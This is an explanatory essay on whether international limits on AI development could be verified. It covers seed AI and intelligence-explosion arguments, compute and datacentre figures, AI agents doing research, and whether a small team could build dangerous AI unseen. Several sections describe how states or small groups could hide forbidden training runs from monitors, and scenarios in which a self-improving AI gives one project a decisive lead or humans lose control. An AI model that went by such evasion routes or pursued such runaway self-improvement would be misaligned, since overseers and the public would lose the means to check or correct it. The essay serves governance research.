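# Verifying limits on AI development: large projects and small teams

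## Seed AI, verification and the argument that links them

Researchers have proposed international agreements to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI), much as earlier treaties limited missiles and nuclear tests. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted one in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research, while people keep using current safe applications. The parties would not trust one another, so each would want to verify that the others were complying. How well they could do this depends largely on what a forbidden project needs, because a few people with ordinary computers leave almost no trace, while a project with hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, a power station's output and a large staff is easier to detect.

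### Seed AI and the intelligence explosion

The concern behind the strictest proposals goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) reasoned that once a machine is capable enough, people can set it to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" will follow. He gave the idea its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth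 century, which did not happen, but his argument does not depend on the date.

Good started from a machine already far beyond people, but the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started from a much less capable one. LessWrong's *Seed AI*, an entry on an online forum about reasoning and AI, credits him with the term and defines it as a general AI that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human help. The program might begin with minimal intelligence and reach the human level or pass it. The term was in use by June 2001, when Yudkowsky (2001) included a section on it in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. A slightly wider definition suits present technology better, because developers no longer write the core of an AI system line by line. In this wider sense, a seed AI is an AI able to improve its own design, so that each version helps to build a better one. It could help by finding a better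 training method as well as by editing code.

Whether a seed AI would set off an intelligence explosion depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes this using k, which in reactor physics is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces through fission. For an AI, k stands loosely for the further improvement that one unit of improvement yields. If k is one half, a first gain of 1 leads to a gain of ½, then ¼, and the total never passes 2. If k is above one, each gain is bigger than the last and the total grows without limit.

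The time each round takes also matters. The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give a k of 1.0006 on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that must wait for a new chip factory before its next improvement is like Fermi's reactor, and one that can improve by changing its software is closer to the faster case.

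Yudkowsky described three outcomes. In the "fizzle", each further step of progress needs exponentially more work, so w units of work bring a gain of only log(w). A million units then yield a gain of about 14, and reinvesting those 14 raises the next yield by roughly one part in a million. In the "combustion", AIs gradually speed up the world economy, and no single AI contributes more than a small part of the progress. In the "explosion", the first system to get sustained returns from improving itself quickly gets far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky leans towards the explosion because evolution did not need exponentially more effort to get from earlier hominids to modern humans, and because people have never been able to spend the profits of science on larger or faster brains, as an AI could.

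That evidence is indirect, and he conceded that nobody had a strong grasp of how hard it is to improve a general AI. The computer scientist J. S. Hall pointed out a logical gap in the older argument. Even if people can build a machine that equals them, and that machine can build another of the same level, it does not follow that either can improve without limit. So the explosion is a possibility that an agreement might guard against, and the case for doing so rests on the size of the harm as much as on its likelihood.

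### Compute, chips and datacentres

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model's outputs fit a body of data. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Compute is the amount of calculation that training or inference uses. Engineers measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and they describe a training run by its total FLOP.

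AI chips are processors that carry out many of these operations at once. The H100, made by the American company Nvidia, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its rated peak in a number format common in training. It is also used as a unit of measurement. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing capacity of one H100, whatever chips supply it. At peak speed, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take a single H100 more than three centuries. Ten thousand H100s would take about twelve days at peak speed, and rather longer at the speeds chips reach in practice. Developers therefore gather chips in datacentres, buildings with the electricity, cooling and network links to run many computers together.

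Frontier AI means the most capable systems at a given date. Nobody can tell a system's future abilities by inspecting a building, so many proposals use a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a rule applies to a training run or a group of chips. The threshold stands in for capability, but the capability that a given amount of compute produces can change. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute, lets a developer stay under the limit and still build what it was meant to prevent. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that some models also gain new abilities from extra compute at inference, without a new training run.

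### Verification, monitoring and enforcement

*Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024), a background paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), defines verification as an agreed process of collecting and assessing data to inform judgements about a state's compliance. Monitoring, the first of its three phases, only collects the data. Technical analysis follows, and then a judgement on whether the party has kept its obligations.

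In monitoring, a satellite might photograph a large windowless building with rows of cooling units. Analysts estimate from the cooling how much power the building draws and how many chips that power could run. The parties then ask whether anyone declared the site to the monitors, and judge whether it breaks the agreement. Whatever they do next is enforcement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) leaves enforcement outside its scope. Aaron Scher discusses it in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, with options ranging from sanctions to the destruction of infrastructure.

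A treaty can provide for extensive monitoring and still fail at the later steps. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between Washington and Moscow gave each side on-site inspections and a joint commission for disputes. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes how the treaty collapsed in 2019, after each side had accused the other of cheating and the commission could not settle the accusations. The two sides had far less access under their 1972 agreements on missile launchers and missile defences, which they verified through national technical means alone. These are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which it uses without the other side's help.

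### The four premises

The case for thinking that limits on AI are verifiable comes down to four claims.

1. The forbidden project needs large resources.
2. Those resources leave signatures, which are observable traces such as heat, power use or purchases.
3. Monitors can observe the signatures and tell them from permitted activity.
4. They can do so before the project succeeds.

If all four hold, verification is feasible. Each can fail on its own, and different evidence bears on each.

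The first claim is about the least anyone would have to spend to reach the forbidden result. Companies' current spending shows only that this amount is enough, and a smaller amount might also be enough. The claim must also stay true for as long as the agreement lasts, so it depends partly on how fast algorithms improve.

Given the first premise, the second looks safe as long as the resources in question are machines. Chips turn electricity into heat, and somebody has to make, ship and pay for them. Daley calls a big training run "a reasonably visible industrial event", one that can produce evidence before the model is complete. The second premise would look less safe if the scarce resource were a handful of brilliant researchers, because a project could use much of that talent and still show very little from outside.

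Much of the trouble in arms control has come from the third premise. Daley draws on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast missile silos, which are large, fixed and distinctive, with fermenters, which may hold beer, vaccine or a biological weapon. A datacentre falls between the two, because it is fairly easy to find but its chips can serve a permitted product or a forbidden training run. Similar ambiguity limited the nuclear test ban of 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban required inspections on the ground. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

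The fourth premise concerns timing. Daley observes that if monitors discover a run after the developer has trained and copied the model, they have had no warning. How much time they need depends on the breakout time, the interval between starting to cheat and gaining the forbidden capability.

### Two extreme cases, and two kinds of violator

One extreme is an industrial project with hundreds of thousands of chips and its own power supply. The first two premises are true of it almost by definition, and the debate is about whether monitors can tell what the site is doing, and how soon. The other extreme is the basement case, in which a few people write a seed AI on ordinary computers and the program does the rest of the work itself. If this is possible, the first premise is false, and better satellites would not help monitors detect such a project.

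That does not strictly prove verification impossible, since a member of the group might talk. But monitors would have no industrial traces to look for and could watch only people and their computers. Shulman and Armstrong, who compared a race for AI with the race for the atomic bomb, expected that doing this across whole countries would be extremely intrusive. A wide range of cases falls between the extremes, such as a few thousand chips in a warehouse, and it is much less obvious which premises hold for them.

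Arguments about cheating often conflate the size of a project with who runs it. A state may be able to hide a large project on its own territory because it has means of concealment that no company has. It can put a datacentre inside a military base or under a mountain, generate the power on site, keep the chips out of its published trade figures, jail employees who talk and turn inspectors away. A private group can hide only a small project, because the electricity company knows how much power it uses, the chip dealer knows what it ordered, and either can report it to a government that means to keep the agreement and can send the police. If a private group does hide a large project, its government is probably choosing to ignore it, which in effect makes the violation the state's.

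The two kinds of violator call for different evidence. Proof that no amateur could train a frontier model on home computers would not rule out a covert datacentre in a closed military zone, and a perfect count of the world's large datacentres would not rule out training in a basement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* focuses on well-resourced states, as did most of the nuclear debate. Mayhew and colleagues note that as early as March 1946, a board of American consultants warned that inspection alone would not be an adequate safeguard if national governments continued to exploit atomic energy. The inspection system later built by the International Atomic Energy Agency starts with each state's declaration of its nuclear material and facilities, which inspectors check with samples, seals and cameras. Undeclared sites are harder for inspectors because there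 is no declaration to check.

### Why one success matters

Most arms control can still work if one side cheats a little. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 6,000 nuclear warheads each. If one of them had hidden ten more, it would have broken the treaty but enlarged its arsenal by less than 0.2 per cent. The other side would still have had its own arsenal to respond with once it found out.

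A covert seed AI might leave no such chance. In the most extreme scenario Yudkowsky sketched, the leading project is seven days ahead of its nearest rival when self-improvement takes off. That lead grows into a technological advantage so large that the leader can shut down or contain its competitors. The scenario assumes a few secretive projects whose discoveries do not transfer from one to another. Yudkowsky also described the opposite, in which many similar AIs trade their improvements, those behind catch up easily, and nobody gets far ahead. How strict verification has to be depends on which scenario is closer to the truth. If self-improvement stalls, a project that cheats successfully has a better AI but can still be sanctioned, as in the case of the ten hidden warheads. If self-improvement accelerates rapidly, the violator may be beyond the reach of any later penalty, as Shulman and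 Armstrong warned.

Verification also deters a government less if it expects to be out of reach by the time anyone exposes it. UNIDIR lists the political damage from exposure among the benefits of verification, but such a government has less reason to fear that damage. A violation could also harm everyone else even if the violator gains no advantage. In *AI Verification* (2026), the governance researcher Ben Harack names two dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The state that controls it could gain a permanent military advantage, or humans could permanently lose control. He adds that nobody knows how likely either is.

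The basement case is hardest to verify because there could be so many violators. Only a few states could run a large covert project, and monitors can study each of them closely. If small groups could also break the limits in secret, there might be thousands of candidates. If a thousand groups each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding undetected, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeded.

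## What a frontier AI project needs today

The first premise is that the forbidden project needs large resources. The leading developers' training runs, buildings and budgets are enormous today, but the final training run, which most compute thresholds target, takes only a small part of those resources.

### Training runs and the sites that host them

The largest training run with a public estimate is still Grok 4's. Elon Musk's company xAI released the model in July 2025, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used for AI, estimates that training it took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. A hundred thousand H100s would take about two months to do that much computation at peak speed, and nearly six months if they averaged a third of their peak.

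Epoch also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extrapolating that growth for one year after Grok 4 would put the largest run at about 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question about when a run will pass 10²⁷ FLOP, notes that developers often don't disclose how much compute they used. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI has sometimes estimated a model's training compute from its test scores. That method overestimates the compute if the developer has found a more efficient way to train. The closed models of 2026 may well have used more compute than Grok 4, but outsiders cannot say how much.

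Datacentres are easier to measure because analysts can photograph them from above and read their building permits. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest site in November 2026 is at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2, which belongs to Musk's company and led the ranking in September, is second at about 946 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch expects such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, so the order of the top two could easily be wrong. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

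By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from 80,000 H100 equivalents that month to 300,000 by the following June. Training runs that were recently at the frontier are now small jobs for the largest sites. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, originally took 90 to 100 days to train, and the new site would need little more than a day. So even a site too large to hide may have room for a forbidden run of that size among its ordinary work.

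Epoch AI estimates the cost of New Carlisle at about $35 billion. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had combined capital spending of $413 billion in 2025, though not all of it went to frontier AI. Very few organisations could afford to build a site like New Carlisle, and a private group that tried would have to raise the money from people who would ask what it was for.

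### Where the compute goes

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using AI chips equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, with a power draw of 1.9 gigawatts. The estimates for other developers, also in H100 equivalents, are about 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for Musk's xAI. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

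About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference, mostly to answer its roughly one billion users. The other half went to research and development (R&D), and most R&D compute does not go into the models the public sees. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They estimated the cost of each company's final training runs from the compute behind its released models.

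| Developer | Period of R&D spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest goes to experiments at various sizes, synthetic data (training text that an existing model writes), and models that the companies never release. These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP may differ because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. The error margins are wide, but the final run is the smaller part of spending at all three companies, which differ greatly in size and business.

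A rule that counts only the compute of the final training run leaves out most of the work that made the run possible. But a developer that experiments for months beforehand uses chips and electricity throughout, which gives monitors a chance to find the project before the final run begins.

Developers can also move chips quickly from one use to another. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, after tests suggested that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the effect on reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. In the following week the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, but researchers gave more chips to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop. An outside monitor measuring the power this work used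 would have seen little change.

Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent. The world's stock is also growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's entire estimated capacity at the end of 2025. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, as Epoch AI notes, so a project on their scale uses a growing share of the total.

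### How many people, and how many who know

Both the number of chips and the size of the staff matter to verification, because every employee is a possible witness. Anthropic's spending gives a rough estimate of its staff size. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, puts the company's 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training. The other $5.6 billion covered salaries, employee shares, inference for customers and other expenses. If half of that went to staff at an average of $1 million each, Anthropic employed about 2,800 people. Both assumptions are loose, but they suggest a few thousand employees, only some of them researchers and engineers.

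Most of the people who look after a frontier AI developer's hardware work for other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. A gigawatt site might have hundreds of permanent technicians and guards, and several thousand builders during construction. These workers know that the building holds AI chips, but they do not need to know what the chips are computing.

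Far fewer people need to know the purpose of a training run than work on the project. OpenAI describes the research process as designing improvements, writing tests of the model's performance, building the software to try improvements at scale, catching faults during training and merging the successful ideas into the main run. An engineer who keeps the network running could believe that the model is a permitted product, but those who test the model or decide what goes into it would find out what it can do. A plausible guess is that a project like today's would have one or two hundred such people. A state could screen that many, but each would still be a risk. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public letter asking the US government to help develop the means to control the pace of automated AI development.

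### When AI does the research

Frontier AI projects may now need fewer people, because developers hand much of the research to AI agents. An agent is a program, built on a model, that works on a task by itself for minutes or hours, writing code, starting experiments and reading the results. Agents use inference compute in place of researchers' time.

In September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of how much AI contributes to its AI R&D. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI does everything without a person involved. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26 per cent of its AI R&D at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and none at AL5. It based these ratings on its own reading of its internal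 messages and documents. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform.

OpenAI made a similar claim the same month, also based on its own measurements. It said it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Until June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's total working time.

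OpenAI's figures also allow a rough estimate of how many chips its researchers need. Its median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Denain and Wu assume that an H100-class chip rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour, so $600 would rent 8 to 17 chips for a day. The true number is probably lower, since the price to customers normally includes a profit. A thousand researchers at the median would therefore need at most about 17,000 chips, or 1 per cent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. However, the heaviest tenth of users spend more than ten times as much as the median. Epoch AI also finds that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about every month, and six more doublings would multiply it by 64.

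For now, replacing people with agents reduces the number of people who could report a covert project, and it takes only a modest number of extra chips. In a small example from OpenAI, several teams used to hold office hours where researchers brought experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. In a covert project, ending such sessions would mean that fewer people hear what their colleagues are working on.

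But agents also start more experiments, which need chips of their own. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, although the company had also acquired much more compute. OpenAI expects compute may hold research back more as other obstacles shrink. A heavily automated project would therefore probably be harder to detect through informers and easier to detect through its hardware. Better efficiency partly offsets this, because each chip now supports more agent work. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

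People disagree about how far AI can replace staff. The Decoder reports a scenario from Anthropic in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. A covert project of 100 people with that output would be a serious problem for any verification scheme that relies on informers.

So far, neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's figures show that the company could do the same research with fewer people. At OpenAI, over half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents produced. At Anthropic, human review of code has become the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) presents economist Philip Trammell's argument that research cannot be divided among an unlimited number of "virtual researchers", because someone has to coordinate the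 pieces and put them back together.

It is also unclear whether the agents have made AI improve faster. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reviewed the evidence and found it mixed. Anthropic's recent Mythos models were on a new, steeper trend in the company's own tests, but Epoch found no recent speed-up in its independent tests as of August 2026. Such claims merit outside checks. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI abilities, examined an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small and METR's previous research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR also objected that the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it, so doubts about a company's figures do not always mean that progress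 is slower than the company claims.

### What a covert project could leave out

All these figures come from companies that compete for customers and have no need to hide, so a violator could manage with much less. It would not have to serve a billion users, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and it could skip many experiments if it already knew which methods worked. Final runs took about a tenth of R&D spending in 2024. Applying that share to the other half of OpenAI's compute leaves about 5 per cent of the total, or roughly 95 megawatts out of 1.9 gigawatts. That is still an industrial site, but it is just below the 100 megawatts or so at which Epoch starts to track American datacentres, and Epoch warns that smaller sites are harder to find.

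The calculation is crude, and it assumes that copying works. The evidence from companies behind the frontier is mixed. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than a twentieth as much as OpenAI on R&D compute, and a later Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, did as well on hacking tests as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier, though Z.ai's spending may have risen a great deal by then. But Epoch AI points out that both companies still spent far more on experiments than on final runs, so they still had to find things out for themselves. They also had leaders to learn from. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with its Claude models to train on. If an agreement stopped the frontier from advancing, a violator could copy what already existed but would have to discover the next step alone.

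Under an agreement, chips might not stay concentrated in a few giant buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects large runs to stay in a few big datacentres as long as nothing forbids them, but it expects a violator to spread a prohibited run over many smaller sites, perhaps with 5,000 chips each. Twenty such sites, each much smaller than the one at New Carlisle, would supply the 100,000 chips in the Grok 4 calculation.

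## The case that a small team could build it unseen

A violator who divides 100,000 chips among twenty buildings still has to obtain, power and cool all of them. Pessimists about verification reply that only present methods require so many chips, and that somebody will eventually build a dangerous AI with equipment that thousands of people already own. If they are right, the first premise is false.

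### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The worry predates the giant datacentres. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, compared AI with nuclear weapons. Some writers were already citing the failures of nuclear non-proliferation to argue that AI regulation would fail too. Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong traced the main difficulty to the inputs. A bomb needs rare radioactive material and large specialised equipment, and inspectors can look for both. They wrote that AI research needs only skilled researchers and computing hardware, so they expected verification to be highly intrusive.

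The contrast was sharper in 2011 than it is now, because frontier AI has since come to depend on large, specialised computing hardware. It still holds if there is a much cheaper way to build such AI. In any case, Shulman and Armstrong did not think agreement was hopeless. They argued that states have more reason to agree about AI than about nuclear weapons, because deterrence makes one more nuclear power a bearable threat, while an intelligence explosion anywhere would endanger every state. They also suggested that early AI systems might give some powers a decisive lead, which those powers could use to enforce safety rules on everyone else. But by then somebody would already have run part of the risk that the agreement was meant to prevent.

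The American law professor John McGinnis was more pessimistic and opposed heavy regulation. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) argued that competing states would not give up a military advantage, and that even within one state it would be very difficult to stop individuals from doing AI research. He expected computer hardware to match the capacity of a human brain between 2025 and 2030. He also called verification of a ban on producing AI-driven weapons "a task beyond the capability of international institutions", a remark that Tomasik (2013) quotes in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*. His case against controlling research rests instead on the difficulty of stopping individuals.

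In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared two routes to a machine that matches human intelligence. Whole brain emulation, or copying the structure of a particular brain into a computer, needs many kinds of expertise and a lot of equipment. AI research needs only a personal computer, and some of the theory needs only pen and paper. Bostrom wrote that a lone hacker "cannot be excluded", though he thought a seed AI might rest on decades of work by scientists around the world, with one person or a small group supplying the last idea and putting everything together.

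Bostrom was less pessimistic about monitoring. *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, by the sociologist Mark Carrigan, quotes a passage in which Bostrom says that tracking the leading project might require surveillance of only a few well-funded groups, while preventing all unauthorised work would require far more. Even then, he thought, the authorities could fairly easily "identify most capable individuals" who had been seriously interested in the subject for a long time. He meant the majority of capable people, so some would go unidentified, and a talented newcomer would have no long-standing interest for anyone to notice. Carrigan finds the passage politically naive, partly because it assumes that technology firms are not already involved in national security. If they are, an intelligence agency might find a project and prefer to protect it.

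A small team could pose a threat by running a dangerous AI that somebody else has trained, training one by a known method, or discovering a new method for doing so. These writers treat all three as one activity, "AI research". There is good evidence that a small team could run such an AI, but much weaker evidence that it could do the other two.

### Running it on ordinary hardware

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence does not in principle need a power station. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI built on the brain's principles, used this observation to estimate hardware needs in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). His estimate is for an AI that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, which is a high bar.

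Byrnes started from a report by Joe Carlsmith, who estimated that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ electrical pulses cross the brain's synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, every second. Carlsmith counted each pulse as 1 to 100 FLOP. Multiplying the two ranges gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Byrnes preferred the lower end, with at most 10¹⁴ pulses a second at 1 FLOP each.

Byrnes then argued that a well-written program would need even less computing power, because it would carry out the brain's method directly without imitating nerve cells. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but it takes vastly longer if it has to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. Loose imitations of it worked well on the 25-megahertz computers of the 1990s, but a programmer who wanted a perfect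 imitation struggled to run it on a 3-gigahertz computer, a thousand times faster than the console. Byrnes would divide the estimate by perhaps 100 to account for this, though he admits that he gives no justification for the number.

Byrnes settled on 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as a cautious upper limit. The RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, performs about 8.3×10¹³. He therefore gave a 75 per cent chance that one good gaming computer from January 2023 could run such an AI at human speed. His forecast assumes a mature technology, three years after the method becomes widely known, and the first version could be far less efficient.

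Memory might be a tighter limit than speed. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of learned information, despite its 100 trillion synapses. In 2024 he raised that limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The learned information might therefore not fit in the 16 gigabytes of memory Byrnes had assumed, but he kept his headline estimate. He thought it was most likely to be wrong because researchers would miss some principle the brain uses and make up for it with brute force.

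The conclusion changes little even if the AI needs far more computing power than Byrnes's limit. The median forecast of 108 people on the website Metaculus was that an AI on a par with people would need 3×10¹⁷ FLOP per second five years after its first demonstration. That is 3,000 times Byrnes's limit, but 300 H100 chips running at peak speed could supply it. If the chips averaged a third of their peak speed, the operator would need 900. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the power needed for OpenAI's chips, those 900 would draw about a megawatt, and a medium-sized company could house them.

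A small group could probably run a human-level AI once an efficient one existed, but it would first need a copy. Byrnes expects trained models to leak onto criminal markets sooner or later. He adds that adapting a leaked model takes far less compute than training one and may be just as dangerous. One successful training run could therefore supply many violators who could never have trained the model themselves. Unless the parties sign an agreement before anyone has trained the forbidden AI, monitors may have to search for copies on machines that look like any others.

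### Training it from scratch

A person takes about twenty years to become a competent engineer. Byrnes points out that this education uses about twenty times as much compute as one year of the adult's work. He contrasts this with the estimate of Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk, that the same ratio for AI is "several hundred million". Karnofsky apparently extrapolated from large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots and agents.

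The two ratios lead to opposite conclusions about verification. The table shows how much training compute each ratio implies if a human-level AI runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, taking "several hundred million" as 300 million. It also includes Grok 4 and a 2025 estimate by Byrnes, which was a thousandth of the 2×10²⁵ FLOP used for GPT-4.

| Basis of the estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on ten H100s at peak speed |
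|---|---|---|
| A thousandth of GPT-4's compute | 2×10²² | 23 days |
| 20 times a year's running | 6×10²² | 10 weeks |
| Grok 4 | 5×10²⁶ | 1,600 years |
| 300 million times a year's running | 9×10²⁹ | 3 million years |

A small team could afford either of the two smaller runs, while the largest would need almost 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Nobody has shown which ratio would apply to an AI that learned as people do.

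The human ratio may be misleadingly low. Some researchers think that evolution built a great deal of finely tuned machinery into the newborn brain, as if it had already trained for millions of lifetimes. Programmers would have to reproduce that machinery, and the search could take far more computation than the final twenty years of learning. But Byrnes thinks the inherited part is simple enough for a small team to work out by trial and error. Jacob Cannell, who read a draft of the 2023 estimate, objected to it for a different reason. He expected training to need about 1,000 graphics cards because of their limited memory. That is far more than a hobbyist could run at home, but only a hundredth of the 100,000 chips in the Grok 4 calculation.

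Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, guessed that a single gaming card would be enough to train the system as well as run it. In practice he expects researchers to use about ten H100s for perhaps a couple of weeks, and he calls that much hardware "all-but-impossible to track or govern". The two-week figure roughly fits the first row of the table. At the speed he quotes, an RTX 4090 would need more than seven years for 2×10²² FLOP, so his estimate of "many months" on one card must assume a method that needs even less compute. But even if he has underestimated the compute by a factor of a hundred, a thousand H100s could finish the run in about three weeks.

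### Discovering the method

All these training figures apply only if somebody knows what to train. In a 2011 debate reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky described how a small team might find out. The team would look much like the hopeful AI groups of the time. It would gain some deep new insights, combine them with published work, and go down to the basement to build an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. He called this "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed.

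Byrnes gives the fullest recent defence of the idea. He argues that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is more or less one learning method repeated across 100 million similar units. The instructions for the whole brain fit into the human genome, which is fairly small, and they changed little after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans with that same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which had any counterpart on the African savannah. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" which nobody has discovered and which language models lack. He thinks developers make up for its absence with huge amounts of compute and labour.

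Byrnes expects the end of the search to be very quick. He guesses that once the new method does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between zero and 30 more person-years of work. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast centered on language models, allows millions of person-years for the same stretch. Byrnes thinks people could make the jump before the AI started to improve itself, so it would not have to be a seed AI. He thinks the method is "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

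Byrnes's 30 person-years leave out most of the research, because he counts only from the point where the method is clearly relevant to human-level AI. He thinks reaching that point is the hard part. People are doing that earlier work now, largely in the open, by testing small models and publishing the results. So his basement team, like Bostrom's, would be finishing something that a whole field had prepared.

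The brain proves that a general and efficient learning method exists, but people may not find it soon, and their first version may be far less efficient. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of what the layers of the cortex do, but by Byrnes's own account these theories contradict one another and have produced only toy simulations.

The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the debate, doubts that a few insights are ever enough. His example is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build even better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed an audience of a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If any small group could have pulled ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own tools, it was this one, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson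 thinks this happened because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He compared the basement AI to a film villain who invents a whole range of technologies on a private island.

Yudkowsky replied that AI projects took very little from one another. They rewrote their own code, and he compared them to species, whose members share genes only with each other. This comparison fits the industry of 2026 less well, because developers behind the frontier, such as MiniMax, learn from the leaders, so Hanson has the stronger argument on this point. But published insights also help a small team, because it can read what it would otherwise have to discover.

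Hanson was also disputing a stronger claim than the one that matters for verification. He doubted that a tiny project could outgrow the rest of the world combined, but a group can break an agreement by building something much less powerful. He even granted that there was a small chance Yudkowsky was right, and that somebody ought to work on protecting against that possibility.

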